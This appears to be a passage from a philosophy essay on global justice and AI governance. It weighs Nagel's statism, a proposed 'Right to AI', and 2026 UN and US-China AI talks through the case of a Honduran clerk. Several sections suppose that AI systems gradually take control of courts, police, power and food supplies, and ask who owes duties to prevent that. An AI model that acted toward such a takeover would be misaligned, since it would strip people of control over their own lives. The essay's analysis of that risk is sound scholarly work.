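Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a "Right to AI", under which individuals and communities could help govern the systems that shape their lives. They call it a power right, one that would let its holders change what other people may do, as an owner can withdraw permission to enter her house. Their reasons include that decisions affecting the public should include those affected, and that society as a whole produces the data on which companies train AI. *The urban right to AI* (2026) specifies that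 the right includes authority to "contest, revise, and decommission" systems.

This is closer to what Inés lacks. If Hondurans could order the registry's system to be changed or shut down, they would be making its rules in more than name. But the local councils and public audits that Mushkani and colleagues suggest are better suited to a city's systems than to a model that people in a hundred countries use. If Hondurans want a model shut down and Canadians want to keep it, somebody has to decide between them.

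The difference between receiving benefits and having a say also affects how far statism applies. Tallberg and colleagues describe justice as a question of who owes what to whom, and democracy as a question of who has political power over whom. Nagel's argument is about socioeconomic justice, so someone could accept it and still think, as Abizadeh does about border controls, that people subject to a power have a right to take part in deciding how others use it, whatever their country.

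### Who could owe the duty, and who could enforce it

Onora O'Neill's worry about rights whose duties nobody has assigned is less serious here than for many other global problems. Billions of people contribute to climate change, but very few could build an AI system that could displace human authority. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The duty not to release a system that would take control away from people falls first on these companies, and like the duty not to poison a reservoir, it doesn't need to be assigned.

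It is harder to say who must take active steps, such as paying for safety research or helping Honduras train inspectors. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe two views about who has the duties that correspond to human rights. On the first, the duties fall primarily on states and, if states fail, pass to whoever is best able to help. On the second, the duties apply directly to everyone, including companies, but each party has some choice about how to fulfil them. Both views were meant for duties to help people but could equally apply to duties to protect people's influence. On either view, the largest developers would owe the most because they are the most able to act.

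Enforcement depends mainly on governments. Honduras can cancel its contract if it can manage without the system. Canada can regulate the Toronto company, but international law does not oblige it to protect Honduran clerks' influence over their lives. An authority like the one that manages the seabed for mankind could in principle license powerful systems, though governments would control it and could rewrite its powers.

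This right also has to be enforced in advance. If Ruth's landlord keeps her deposit, a tribunal can make him return it. If AI systems had taken control of the courts and the police, there might be nobody left to enforce a judgment against them. The duty would have to be preventive, like the customary duty on climate, and forbid taking serious risks with human control. Critics could then reasonably ask for evidence of the risk, much of which the developers hold.

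### In whose name the new bodies act

In 2023, Tallberg and colleagues found that no institution had become the central global regulator of AI. None of the developments since then has created one.

The UN has set up a scientific panel of 40 experts from 37 countries. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* notes that they serve for three years, independently of any government, institution or company. In a preliminary report published on 1 July 2026, just before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, the panel found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models or take a meaningful part in governing them. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned that the longer AI advanced without common rules, "the less say governments and people will have in the outcome".

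The journalist Maria Ressa, one of the panel's chairs, said it was committed to the facts, the evidence and humanity. This does not make the panel humanity's representative in Hobbes's sense, because human beings did not authorise it to act for them, and it does not claim to be one. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* describes the panel's role as scientific and not regulatory. The Global Dialogue is a meeting of member states, so Inés takes part only through the Honduran government.

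The United States and China have more power over AI than the UN does, and they have dealt with each other directly. In November 2024, they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces, both describe an arrangement between two countries but use different names for the dialogue. The American statement calls it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

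By November, the plans included sharing AI testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Experts who spoke to VOA expected a system for notifying each other of incidents, not joint rules for AI. One of them, Paul Triolo, said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents.

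The agreement closest to a right against disempowerment came from Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is a promise to keep some of the most important decisions in human hands, but VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included it. A person can also be involved in a decision without having much control over it, like the officials who have 72 seconds for each file. Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

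On Nagel's account, these are bargains between states, like the trade agreements he discussed. Hondurans did not take part in the talks between the United States and China, even through their government. Other people have spoken up for humanity without a mandate. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He may well be right, but as an executive of a leading developer, he would also be among those who owe the duty.

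### When nobody rules in people's name

Nagel's theory seems to have a troubling implication for AI, though he did not draw it himself. On his account, Inés can demand equality from a ruler only if he rules her by force and in her name. She can still demand it from the Honduran state as long as the state claims to act for its citizens, even if machines make most of its decisions. Nagel's condition covers colonial governments, so it would cover this government too.

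But suppose the systems eventually control the power stations, the food warehouses and the police drones, and the Honduran state gradually disappears. The systems issue no laws and ask nobody to accept anything, but they open some doors and keep others locked. By Nagel's test, nobody would rule in Inés's name, so her claim to equality would lapse when she had lost the most.

AI would also strengthen the objection about the tyrant who claims no authority. Real tyrants claim authority partly because they need soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, who are more likely to obey if they think they ought to. A ruler whose machines did all these jobs would have much less need to claim it, so AI could make the pure tyrant a realistic possibility.

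Like the warlord's victim, Inés would still have her basic rights, but they would not help her if everyone were safe and fed while some people got far more than others for no reason. Nagel's defenders could say that her real complaint is against the government that gave up its authority while it still acted in her name. A trustee who gives away the trust's money wrongs the beneficiaries at that moment, even if nobody can recover the money later.

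This defence is strong if a government deliberately hands over power. It is weaker if people lose control gradually, because no single official gives up enough to deserve the blame. Still, a government that acts in its citizens' name ought to notice how much of its work it has handed over. For example, a ministry that hands over a tenth of its remaining decisions each year could count how many it has given up.

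If machines provided Honduras with security and stable property, Inés would no longer help to provide them, and under the reciprocity theory she would have no better claim than Ruth's brother Daniel, who cannot contribute. Theories based on coercion do not have this weakness, because more force creates a greater need for justification. But if the machines are not moral agents, they owe her nothing under any theory, and her claims must be against the people who built or deployed them.

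A follower of Nagel could avoid the lapse by saying that whoever takes over a government's power also takes over its duties to the people it ruled, as a new government inherits the debts of the old one. Inés would then keep her claim to equality against anyone who controlled the systems, whether or not they claimed to act for her. But this would drop the condition that her present rulers must act in her name, which Nagel needs to exclude her claim on Canada.
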